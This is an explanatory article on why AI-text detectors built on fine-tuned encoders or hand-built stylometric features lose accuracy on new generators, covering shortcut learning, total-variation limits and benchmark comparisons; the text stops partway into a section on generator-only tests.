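# How textual and numerical features fail when AI-text detectors meet a new generator

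## The two kinds of features and what changes when the generator changes

An AI-text detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Schools, employers and publishers now act on the results. *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) defines detection as a classification function that takes a text and returns 1 for AI or 0 for human. Most detectors first compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, and return 1 if the score reaches a cut-off. The company behind a language model can make detection easier by hiding a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the model's output. Without a watermark, a detector can use only the finished text.

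Detectors commonly get evidence from a text in two ways. One is to pass the text through a neural language model and use the vector it outputs, a long list of numbers known as a text representation or embedding. In papers that use them, these are called "textual" features. The other is to use hand-built features, which are numbers obtained by applying an explicit rule to the text or asking a fixed question about it, such as vocabulary diversity or the number of paragraphs. Depending on the paper, these are called numerical, stylometric, structural or linguistic features.

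With either kind of feature, developers train the detector by fitting a classifier to texts labelled as human or AI. The AI texts come from whichever generators were available at the time. A generator here means a language model together with its prompt and sampling settings. New generators keep appearing, and Kumarage and colleagues describe poor transfer to them as a well-recognised weakness of trained detectors.

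### From a text to a vector

An encoder is the network that computes a text representation. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example, and RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa are later relatives. They all first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. BERT's list has 30,522 entries. Rare words are split into several tokens. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (Morloher, Reschke and Mady, 2026) gives the example of "airlifted", which yields the fragment "ifted". Detectors built on these encoders usually discard everything after the 512th token, so only the opening of a long essay affects the result.

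Each token then receives a starting vector, which in BERT has 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through twelve layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of the others. The weights depend on the tokens, so "bank" ends up with one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". The detector needs a single vector for the whole text, so BERT-style encoders put a special marker before the first word and use the marker's final vector as the summary. Other systems average all the token vectors.

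An encoder learns a great deal before it is trained on labelled AI text. BERT learned to predict hidden words, and ELECTRA learned to spot words that a second, smaller model had swapped in. Neither task involves authorship. The resulting vector mixes topic, grammar and tone across 768 entries, none of which is a named feature.

To get from the vector to a score, the detector needs a classification head. The simplest one is a weighted sum:

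$$p(x) = \sigma\big(w \cdot h(x) + b\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the vector for text $x$, $w$ is a list of 768 weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is $-\log p(x)$ for an AI text and $-\log(1-p(x))$ for a human one. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one.

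A frozen probe and a fine-tuned detector can share this formula, but they differ in which weights are trained. Training a frozen probe changes only the 769 numbers in the head and leaves the encoder as it was. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights, about 110 million of them in BERT, so $h(x)$ itself becomes a different function. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, fine-tunes RoBERTa with no frozen layers. By contrast, *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) includes a test in which a small sentence encoder turns each text into 384 numbers and an ordinary classifier classifies the text from those numbers.

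*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) compares a frozen probe fitted on about 25 labelled texts per class with a detector fine-tuned on roughly 30,000 samples. A probe can only draw a boundary through a space that was fixed before the labels were used, whereas fine-tuning can reshape the space around anything that separates the two classes in the training data. This includes generator-specific artifacts, which are regularities in one generator's output that other generators do not share.

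### Features built by hand

Hand-built feature sets vary a lot in size. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses 14 features, while *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) uses 284. Most of these features fall into a few groups.

Vocabulary features measure how varied the words are. The best known is the type-token ratio, the number of different words $V$ divided by the total number of words $N$:

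$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

Word entropy uses the whole frequency distribution. If word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times, then

$$H = -\sum_{w} \frac{n_w}{N}\,\log_2 \frac{n_w}{N}$$

Entropy is low when a few words dominate and high when the text spreads its words evenly. Take this invented passage:

> The rain stopped at noon. The river kept rising. After the rain, the river flooded fields.

It has 16 words. "The" occurs four times, "rain" and "river" twice each, and eight other words once each. That makes 11 different words and a type-token ratio of 11/16, or about 0.69. For the entropy, "the" contributes ¼ × 2 = 0.5 bits, "rain" and "river" contribute ⅛ × 3 = 0.375 bits each, and the eight single words contribute 1/16 × 4 = 0.25 bits each. The total is 3.25 bits, compared with 4 bits for 16 words with no repetition.

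Text length distorts both type-token ratio and entropy. Repeating the passage halves its type-token ratio to 0.34, although the writing has not changed. Repetition does not affect entropy, but in ordinary prose entropy tends to rise with length because longer texts bring in new words. Baidya and colleagues therefore pair each human answer with an AI answer whose word count is within 20% of the human answer's. Without a step like this, a feature meant to measure vocabulary may partly measure length.

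Sentence-length variation is usually the standard deviation of the number of words per sentence. For $S$ sentences with lengths $L_1, \dots, L_S$ and mean length $\bar{L}$,

$$s_L = \sqrt{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(L_i - \bar{L}\right)^2}$$

The sentences in the passage have 5, 4 and 7 words, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.25. Many writers call this quantity "burstiness", but Shan and colleagues use the word for the dispersion of word frequencies, so its meaning can differ between papers.

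Syntactic features describe grammar, such as the share of nouns or verbs, the depth of the tree that a parser draws for a sentence, and the number of subordinate clauses. Readability formulas combine sentence length with word length. The Flesch reading ease score, for example, is 206.835 minus 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, minus 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Other features cover punctuation and layout. *SV-Detect* (2026) includes em dashes, curly quotation marks, bold type, headers and code blocks, each as a count and as a rate per 1,000 characters.

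Discourse features describe how the parts of a text connect. Simple ones count connectives such as "moreover" and "in conclusion". More ambitious ones record numerical answers to a fixed set of questions about each text. Baidya and colleagues do something like this with a neural network, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, which rates each text on seven points, including personal voice and structural neatness.

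Perplexity sits on the same border. It measures how surprised a language model is by a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1}\cdot\frac{1}{p_2}\cdots\frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, which Smirnov calls typical. AI text tends to have low perplexity. With GPT-2 Small as the reference model, Baidya and colleagues found a median of 11 for ChatGPT's answers and 44 for human ones.

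Perplexity is a single number with a clear definition, so many authors group it with the hand-built features. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (Mady, Reschke and Schuller, 2026) includes eight GPT-2 perplexity statistics among its 62 hand-built features. But the same text has a different perplexity under a different reference model. If a "numerical" detector that uses perplexity does well, some of its performance may come from the neural language model behind the perplexity scores, so it is safer to look at perplexity separately.

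A numerical feature can still depend on wording, so a hand-built one can be as tied to a particular generator as anything in an embedding. Replacing the second "rain" in the passage with "downpour", for example, raises the type-token ratio to 0.75. In El Attar and colleagues' set, 113 of the 284 features belong to the emotional and psycholinguistic groups, which rest on ratings of individual words. *SV-Detect* goes further and counts the words "utilizing", "endeavor" and "showcase", and Baidya and colleagues measure the density of phrases like "it is worth noting". If only one generation of chatbots favors this wording, these features will become less useful for detecting later ones.

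### Generator shift and domain shift

The AI text that a detector meets is a mixture. Let $g$ stand for a generator, $t$ for a subject or type of text, and $P_g(x \mid t)$ for the probability that generator $g$ produces text $x$ when the subject is $t$. Then

$$P(x \mid \text{AI}) = \sum_{g} \pi_g \sum_{t} q(t)\, P_g(x \mid t)$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of the AI text that comes from generator $g$ and $q(t)$ is the share of texts on subject $t$. In the training data, $\pi_g$ is above zero for a limited set of generators. Generator shift means that the shares $\pi_g$ change. In the case that matters most, a generator whose share was zero in training now supplies some or all of the AI text. The subjects $q(t)$ and the human text stay as they were.

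Domain shift is a change in the topic, genre, source or formatting of the texts, whoever wrote them. It alters both $q(t)$ and the human text. If a new chatbot puts every answer into bullet points, that is a change in the generator. But if a website strips the line breaks from everything its users post, the domain has changed, because human posts lose their line breaks too.

By the definition above, the prompt and sampling settings are part of the generator, so changing either makes a new generator even if the model's name stays the same. Shan and colleagues run one Llama model at three settings of temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Morloher and colleagues tell their models to write like a local reporter and to avoid "typical AI filler words". In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and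 Roth (2026) test unseen prompts, models and datasets separately.

The two shifts have different symptoms. Under pure generator shift, the human texts come from the same source as before, so a detector with an unchanged cut-off should wrongly flag the same share of them, and any added errors should be missed AI texts. If false positives also rise, something else has changed, most likely the domain. This reasoning assumes that the detector scores each text on its own. One feature in El Attar and colleagues' set violates that assumption because it counts the words in a text that occur only once in the entire training or test collection. Adding a new generator's output to the collection can therefore lower the count for an unchanged human essay.

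Real datasets often change both the generator and the kind of text. Shen and colleagues draw on FAID, a benchmark of academic writing that separates the two. One of its test sets keeps the academic text but uses three unseen model families, another keeps the known families but uses English-exam essays, and a third changes both. Results from the first test set are evidence about generator shift. Training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another usually involves both shifts, whatever the paper calls it.

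### Ranking well and deciding well

Two rates describe a detector at a given cut-off. The true positive rate, or AI recall, is the share of AI texts that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly calls AI, and one minus this is human recall. Plain accuracy can mislead when the classes differ in size. Morloher and colleagues' news test has 3,597 AI texts and 1,199 human ones, so a program that answered "AI" every time would be 75% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the two recalls:

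$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{AI recall} + \text{human recall})$$

The same program scores 50%, no better than chance. Some papers report this quantity as average recall. Others report macro F1, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each class and averages the two results. Precision is the share of a detector's "AI" (or "human") verdicts that are correct.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does away with the cut-off. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a random AI text scores above a random human text. A value of 0.5 is guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and this is how it can hide a failure. Suppose a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 gives these scores:

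| Texts | Scores | Called AI at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0 of 4 |
| AI, generator seen in training | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 4 of 4 |
| AI, new generator | 0.42, 0.45, 0.48, 0.60 | 1 of 4 |

Every text from the new generator still scores above every human text, so AUROC is 1 for both generators, but balanced accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%. A cut-off of 0.41 would restore it to 100%, but finding that cut-off requires labelled texts from the new generator, which nobody has when a new model comes out.

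Morloher and colleagues found something very similar. One of their RoBERTa detectors reached an AUROC of 0.995 on local news from three unfamiliar models but caught only 48% of the AI texts at a threshold of 0.5. Both the domain and the generators had changed. Scores can also shift upward. A DeBERTa detector in Baidya and colleagues' benchmark kept an AUROC of 0.876 on a new dataset, but its accuracy dropped to 57% because it gave human texts an average score of 0.85.

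*Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out another weakness of AUROC. The metric gives equal weight to the whole curve, including cut-offs that no school could use because they would wrongly flag half of all human writers. Many papers therefore also report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or 5%. But they often set the cut-off using the test data, which again assumes labels that a real user would lack.

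A fixed threshold is the stricter test. The researcher chooses the cut-off on the original data and doesn't change it afterwards. Mady, Reschke and Schuller try every value from 0.10 to 0.90 in steps of 0.01 and keep the one with the best balanced accuracy on held-out validation texts. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) uses the cut-off that catches the most AI text while flagging at most 5% of 2,000 human texts, then applies it to other benchmarks. Smirnov found that the same detector flags 40% of formal student essays at one cut-off and 5.5% at another, so two detectors are comparable only if their cut-offs are set in the same way.

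### Leaving one generator out

Researchers usually simulate a new generator by leaving a known one out of the training data. In leave-one-generator-out testing with, for example, seven generators, they train the detector on human texts and the output of six generators, then test it on the seventh generator's output and human texts it has not seen. They repeat this until each generator has been held out once, and the average of the seven results estimates how well the detector handles unfamiliar output. Leave-one-domain-out testing does the same with topics or sources. Shen and colleagues use it on a benchmark with ten domains and keep the pool of generators constant, so the drop in performance they report measures domain shift alone.

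Testing a detector on a new generator requires deciding what counts as new. If the detector has trained on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the 30-billion version is hardly new. El Attar and colleagues therefore sort their 30 models into seven families and hold out a whole family at a time. A harsher design trains on only one generator. Baidya and colleagues do this with five models and test each resulting classifier on all five. This gives a five-by-five grid, with each classifier's results on its own training generator along the diagonal.

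Every generator in the collection also needs to have written on every kind of subject. In the English part of M4, a widely used benchmark, all the LLaMA texts are peer reviews and all the Dolly 2 texts are how-to articles. A detector's low score on Dolly 2 could therefore come from the model or from the how-to articles, and we can't tell which from the Dolly 2 scores alone.

The age of the generators limits even a clean design. El Attar and colleagues took 27 of their 30 models from a benchmark published in 2024. They added three newer ones to the main set and also tested on a much more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-sol. That last test used four new text domains, so it mixes generator shift with domain shift.

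## What theory predicts about each kind of failure

Training favours any difference that separates the AI texts from the human texts in the training data, whether it holds for every language model or only for the one that wrote the AI texts. Most theory about how detectors fail on new generators starts from this fact.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when conditions change. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons using images that always show stars in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network classifies new images with the same layout easily, but does no better than chance once the shapes can appear in any corner. It had learned location, and nothing in the training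 images distinguished that rule from the intended one, shape. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, for example from a metal token on the scan, and then relied on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

Training encourages a classifier to rely on one easy cue. A network can learn to separate two classes without modelling what a typical member of either looks like, and the standard cross-entropy loss does little to make it learn a second feature. For an AI text that the detector scores at $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit has size $1-p$. If one easy cue already brings the score to 0.99, the gradient is 0.01, a fiftieth of its size at 0.5, so subtler cues get very little training.

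A detector built on a fine-tuned encoder can come to rely on an artifact specific to one generator. Suppose the only generator in the training data begins most answers by restating the question and uses a slightly narrower vocabulary than people do. The encoder can reach a low training loss from the openings alone, so it may learn little about vocabulary. When a new model drops the habit, the detector loses most of the signal it learned to use, even if the new model's vocabulary is just as narrow. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI-text detection in *Breaking the Generator Barrier* and call such artifacts unstable because new models appear so quickly.

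More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem, because the habit also appears in the extra texts. Pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text doesn't either. Geirhos and colleagues cite a case where BERT scored above chance on a test of argument comprehension by using the word "not" as a cue.

A network can rely more on a less predictive feature because it is easier to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They hid two signals in vectors of 100 numbers. The core signal indicated the correct class 90% of the time, while the shortcut signal was less reliable but up to 64 times larger. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut signal more than the statistically optimal rule would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models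 showed little of it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme version, in which networks used only the simplest feature and stayed highly confident when several complex features contradicted it.

These experiments used synthetic data and images, so they don't measure how strong the bias is in a detector built on RoBERTa. They give a reason to expect more bias from a fine-tuned encoder than from a linear probe on a frozen one. But a small calculation shows that a linear detector without this bias can still fail badly.

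### A worked example with two signals

Suppose a detector computes two numbers from each text. One is a shared signal, on which many generators differ from people. The other is an artifact of the old generator, which supplied the training data. Within each source, the two numbers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Human texts average 0 on both, while the old generator's texts average 1.5 on the shared signal and 3 on the artifact.

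The optimal detector for these data is a weighted sum whose weights are proportional to the two gaps:

$$\text{score} = 1.5 \times \text{shared signal} + 3 \times \text{artifact}$$

For any weighted sum with weights $w$, and any generator whose averages differ from the human ones by $\delta$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w \cdot \delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. For the old generator, $w$ and $\delta$ are both (1.5, 3), with length 3.35, so AUROC is $\Phi(2.37)$, or 0.991.

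A new generator matches the old one on the shared signal but lacks the artifact, so its averages are (1.5, 0). The table compares the detector with a simpler one that uses only the shared signal. Each has a fixed threshold halfway between the average human score and the old generator's average score.

| Signals used | Generator | AUROC | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
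| Both | Old | 0.991 | 95% | 5% |
| Both | New | 0.682 | 16% | 5% |
| Shared only | Old | 0.856 | 77% | 23% |
| Shared only | New | 0.856 | 77% | 23% |

The two-signal detector misses 84% of the new generator's texts, even though the shared signal is as strong in them as in the old generator's. This happens because the artifact has twice the weight of the shared signal and accounts for four fifths of the score's variance, and that share is noise for the new generator. The detector still flags 5% of human texts, as expected under pure generator shift.

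The one-signal detector transfers perfectly to the new generator, but it flags 23% of human writers, which would be unacceptable in a school. If we raise its threshold until it flags as few human texts as the two-signal detector, it catches 43% of the AI texts from either generator. The two-signal detector catches 95% from the old generator but only 16% from the new one. A developer who tested only on the old generator would therefore choose the two-signal detector.

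Adding a second generator to the training data changes the weights. Suppose half the AI training texts now come from a generator at (1.5, 0), which lacks the artifact. The artifact then separates the classes less cleanly, so linear discriminant analysis, a standard way to fit a weighted sum, reduces its weight from 3 to 0.71 and leaves the shared signal's weight at 1.5. AUROC rises to 0.831 for generators without the artifact and falls only to 0.969 for the old generator. This is one plausible reason why Pu and colleagues found that their detector kept improving as they trained it on more varied generators. Adding generators helps in this way only if they lack the artifact; if they all restate the question, for example, the detector would still learn to rely on restated questions.

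Developers might also train a new generator to restate questions less often than people do. Its averages might then be (1.5, −1), and the original detector's AUROC would be 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A detector fitted to this generator would reach 0.90.

### How a small hand-built set fails

A detector can't rely on an artifact that none of its features measure. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut in their toy example, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image. A short list of hand-built features can likewise keep a text detector from relying on generators' habits, if the list omits the features that pick them up.

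The drawback of a small feature set is that there may be no other feature to compensate when one fails. Suppose a detector uses only the shared signal, and a later generator averages 0.3 on it instead of 1.5. The generator's texts then fall almost entirely inside the human range. AUROC drops to 0.58, and at the old threshold the detector catches 33% of the AI texts while still flagging 23% of the human ones. Such a shift can also happen without a new model. Smirnov found that raising the sampling temperature led a detector to classify as human most of the AI texts it had previously caught.

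A feature can also reverse direction. Suppose the old generator used a narrower vocabulary than people, and the detector learned to treat that as a sign of AI. If a later model used a wider vocabulary than people, the detector would rate its texts as more human than those people wrote. In the example, a generator that averages −0.5 on the shared signal gives an AUROC of 0.36. Reversing the rule would fix this only for the new generator, and only after someone had labelled enough of its texts to notice the problem. While both generators are in use, no single cut-off on that feature detects both.

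A change in the human texts can also cause a reversal. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) reviews 73 papers, including studies that disagree on whether AI text is more or less lexically diverse than human text, depending on which human texts were used for comparison. AUROC depends only on the gap between the human and AI averages. If the detector were applied to writers who average 2 on the shared signal, the unchanged generator, at 1.5, would score below them, and the gap would reverse. At the old threshold of 0.75, the detector would flag 89% of these writers, and this jump in false positives marks the reversal as domain shift.

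### The limit that overlap sets

The failures discussed so far come from detectors that use the wrong signals. Other failures occur because the generator's texts overlap so much with human texts that no detector could separate them.

Total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart two distributions are. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that the machine produces text $x$, and $H(x)$ the probability that a human does. Then

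$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert M(x) - H(x)\rvert$$

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of texts. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) relates TV to detector error. If half of all texts are human and half are AI, the lowest average error any detector can achieve is $\frac{1}{2}(1-\text{TV})$, even if it knows both distributions exactly.

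Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn TV into a limit on AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

The limit follows from the definition of TV. At any cut-off, the texts that a detector labels as AI form a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The ROC curve therefore never rises above a line that starts at a height of TV, rises with a slope of 1, and flattens when it reaches 1. The area under that line is the right-hand side of the formula.

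An AUROC above 0.9 thus requires a TV above about 0.55, and a TV below 0.2 keeps AUROC under 0.7. Catching most AI text at a low false positive rate requires an even larger TV. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, if TV is 0.89, a plagiarism checker that flags fewer than 1% of human texts cannot catch more than 90% of AI ones, because the detection rate cannot exceed the false positive rate plus TV (0.01 + 0.89 = 0.90). These limits apply to any detector that works from the text, whatever features it uses.

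The bound helps separate two causes of failure in the worked example. Between human texts and the new generator at (1.5, 0), TV is 0.55, so AUROC can't exceed 0.90. The best detector for that generator reaches 0.856, while the old two-signal detector reaches 0.682. Greater overlap explains the fall from 0.991 to 0.856. Badly placed weights explain the further fall to 0.682, which retraining could recover. But if a generator lacks the artifact and also averages 0.3 on the shared signal, TV is 0.12 and the bound is 0.61, so retraining even on a million of its texts would not produce a useful detector from these two signals.

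Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text, but this is uncertain. They support it with an experiment on four sizes of GPT-2. They sorted the tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups in the models' output with those in human web text. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. But sorting about 50,000 tokens into five groups discards most of the differences between texts, so the full TV could be much larger and need not follow the same trend. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web text, whereas chatbots receive further training in how to answer. Kirichenko's review cites work by Reinhart and colleagues (2025) in which grammatical and rhetorical differences from human text persisted in larger models and were stronger in instruction-tuned ones.

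A small TV also matters less when the detector has more text to examine. In response to the bound, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the TV between two sources approaches 1 exponentially as the number of independent samples grows. In the example, averaging the shared signal over 25 texts from the generator at 0.3 would restore AUROC to 0.856. This helps a platform check an account with hundreds of posts, but it helps a teacher with one essay less, since the essay's sentences are not independent samples. Schnell notes that a longer text can't make the best detector worse, but that the definition of TV doesn't guarantee that the error will approach zero.

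### What a restricted set of features can gain

Hand-built features are computations on a text, and computing something from a text can't add information about who wrote it. This is the data-processing inequality. If $Y$ is the label, $X$ the text and $f(X)$ any set of features, then

$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. TV obeys the same rule, so the features of human and AI texts can never be further apart than the texts themselves. Perplexity is no exception. The reference model contributes knowledge of language, but once the model is fixed, the perplexity of a text depends only on the text.

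Hand-built features therefore can't beat an ideal detector that has the full text, on old generators or new ones. When they beat a real text detector on an unseen generator, the text detector must have used the text poorly. Hand-built features leave out information, which can stop the classifier from fitting a rule that extrapolates badly.

The inequality compares features with the text, so it doesn't establish whether they carry less information than an embedding, which is also computed from the text and may lose information. For instance, a paragraph count for a whole essay covers text beyond the encoder's 512-token limit. If the hand-built features perform better on long documents, the reason may therefore have nothing to do with extrapolation.

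A result from the theory of domain adaptation shows what a developer gains and loses by restricting the detector. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, apply it to changing generators while treating human text as stable:

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ are the detector's error rates on the old and new data. The term $d$ measures the difference between the two datasets using the set of rules that the detector could have learned. It is twice the largest change, between old and new data, in how often two rules from that set disagree. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of old-data and new-data error rates that any single rule in the set achieves.

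Removing features leaves fewer rules that could tell the datasets apart, so $d$ can't increase. But the best remaining rule may be worse, which raises $\lambda$ and usually $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$. In the worked example, rules that use only the shared signal can't distinguish the old data from the new, so $d$ is zero. Their error is 23% on both datasets. The two-signal detector's error is only 5% on the old data but rises to 44% on the new data, averaged over human and AI texts.

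The bound is too loose to predict such numbers. For the shared signal, it allows an error as high as 68% on the new data, three times the actual error. It can explain why a restricted detector might transfer better, but not predict whether a particular one will.

### Whether the kind of feature decides what transfers

The theory doesn't guarantee that textual features are specific to one generator or that numerical features are shared across generators. The formula for AUROC in the worked example contains the weights and the gaps between the averages, and it is the same whether a signal is textual or numerical. For example, the artifact could be a count of em dashes, and the shared signal could be a direction in BERT's vector that tracks how predictable a text is. A frozen probe that used this direction would then still work on the new generator, while a detector that relied on the em dash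 count would fail.

There is already evidence against each half of the inference. For textual features, Smirnov split a fine-tuned detector into a part inherited from pretraining and a part added by fine-tuning, and found that the inherited part accounts for most of the transfer to unseen generators. For numerical features, El Attar and colleagues found that many of their hand-built features depended on the model family or the type of text, with measures of lexical richness the main exception.

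A hand-built feature can also act as a shortcut in the full sense that Geirhos and colleagues describe. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a study of detectors that use explicit features, concludes that their high accuracy came from learning what the AI texts in the training data looked like rather than what AI language is like in general. Tree-based models did best on familiar data but overfitted its quirks, while linear models had lower peak accuracy but generalised more reliably. Hermann and colleagues found a similar contrast between linear and nonlinear networks. Comparing a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a linear model on ten hand-built features therefore can't isolate the effect of the features, because the two also differ in the classifier and the number of trainable weights.

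In theory, a fine-tuned encoder can pick up many more artifacts than a detector that uses a short list of features. If both are trained on only one or two generators, the encoder should therefore start with higher accuracy but lose more of it on a new generator. The feature-based detector should hold steadier only until a generator changes the features on its list. Training on varied generators should shrink the difference. Adding hand-built features to a text detector may not protect it, because a detector fitted on the old generator will still rely most on whichever signal best separated that generator's texts from human writing.

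## Benchmarks and competitions that test both kinds on the same data

When researchers tested both kinds of detector on the same unfamiliar prose, fine-tuned text detectors usually kept more of their accuracy than detectors that use hand-built features. On computer code, the detectors with hand-built features have sometimes kept more. Most of these tests changed the type of text along with the generator, and only a few isolate the effect of the generator.

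### One benchmark, two datasets

Baidya and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using two collections of answers to questions. HC3 pairs human answers with ChatGPT's and covers Reddit, finance, medicine, computer science and general knowledge. ELI5 pairs human answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with answers to 15,000 of the same questions by Mistral-7B, a small open model. After matching lengths, the researchers had about 37,000 training texts from HC3 and 23,000 from ELI5, half of them human. They trained each detector separately on each dataset and tested each version on both.

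They built two sets of features. The smaller has 22, such as type-token ratio, comma density and the variation in sentence length. The larger has more than 60 and adds parts of speech, readability formulas, stock AI phrases and the perplexity of each sentence under GPT-2. They trained several standard classifiers on these features. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the features, and the support vector machine (SVM) separates the classes with a curved boundary. A random forest averages many decision trees, while XGBoost adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.

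The text detectors were five fine-tuned encoders and a small convolutional network that learned short word patterns without pretraining. The table gives AUROC, with the training dataset named first.

| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | ELI5 to ELI5 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 features, logistic regression | 0.888 | 0.845 | 0.741 | 0.743 |
| 22 features, random forest | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.783 | 0.634 |
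| 22 features, SVM | 0.799 | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.599 |
| 60+ features, logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.945 | 0.673 | 0.735 |
| 60+ features, random forest | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.856 | 0.885 |
| 60+ features, XGBoost | >0.999 | 0.997 | 0.863 | 0.904 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.908 |
| RoBERTa | >0.999 | >0.999 | 0.974 | 0.966 |
| ELECTRA | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.960 | 0.932 |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.958 | 0.931 |
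| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.953 | 0.876 | 0.889 |
| Convolutional network | >0.999 | 0.998 | 0.830 | 0.843 |

XGBoost does as well as any encoder on familiar data, but in the crossed tests the five encoders average 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the larger feature set and 0.70 for the smaller one. Every encoder except DeBERTa scored higher on both crossed tests than any hand-built detector did on either.

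The effect of adding features also depends on the classifier. Going from 22 features to more than 60 raised logistic regression's AUROC within HC3 from 0.888 to 0.972 but lowered it on ELI5 from 0.741 to 0.673. We would expect this if some of the new features measured habits of ChatGPT or quirks of HC3. The random forest improved with the extra features in both crossed tests. So the finding in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* that linear models generalise more reliably than tree-based ones does not hold for the larger feature set here.

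GPT-2 Small's perplexity alone transferred better than XGBoost with all 60 features. It gave an AUROC of 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5, with no training on labelled texts. XGBoost did worse in both crossed tests, although its features included a slightly different measure of GPT-2 perplexity, calculated sentence by sentence. As in the worked example, XGBoost probably gave too much weight to features that suit the training generator. Baidya and colleagues credit XGBoost's transfer to the variation in perplexity between sentences. They may be right, but they added dozens of other features at the same time.

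Like the encoders, the convolutional network learns from the words themselves. It was nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred slightly worse than XGBoost, which suggests that the encoders' advantage comes from pretraining rather than from using the text as such. Smirnov's finding about the part inherited from pretraining also supports this explanation.

Going from HC3 to ELI5 changes both the generator and the domain, and the errors show that both changes mattered. XGBoost trained on HC3 gave ELI5's human texts an average score of 0.07 and Mistral's texts 0.50, so it mostly failed by missing AI text. RoBERTa gave Mistral's texts an average of 0.999, but its average for human texts rose from 0.06 on HC3 to 0.41 on ELI5, and it flagged about 40% of the human answers at a threshold of 0.5. A new generator can't cause these false positives, so something about ELI5's human texts must have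 caused them.

DeBERTa's human average rose further, from 0.22 to 0.85. Baidya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to HC3's formal style. That explanation is hard to accept because 16,153 of HC3's 23,363 questions come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5. A difference in how the two datasets were collected or cleaned seems at least as likely. DeBERTa was also difficult to train because lower-precision arithmetic wiped out its gradients and reloading a saved copy reset some of its weights. Its results may therefore reflect this training run more than text detectors in general.

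### Changing only the generator

Baidya and colleagues also tested the five encoders trained on HC3 on answers from five other models: TinyLlama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B. Each model answered questions from each dataset, writing 200 answers per dataset. On HC3, the human texts came from the same source as in training, so little besides the generator changed in this part of the test.

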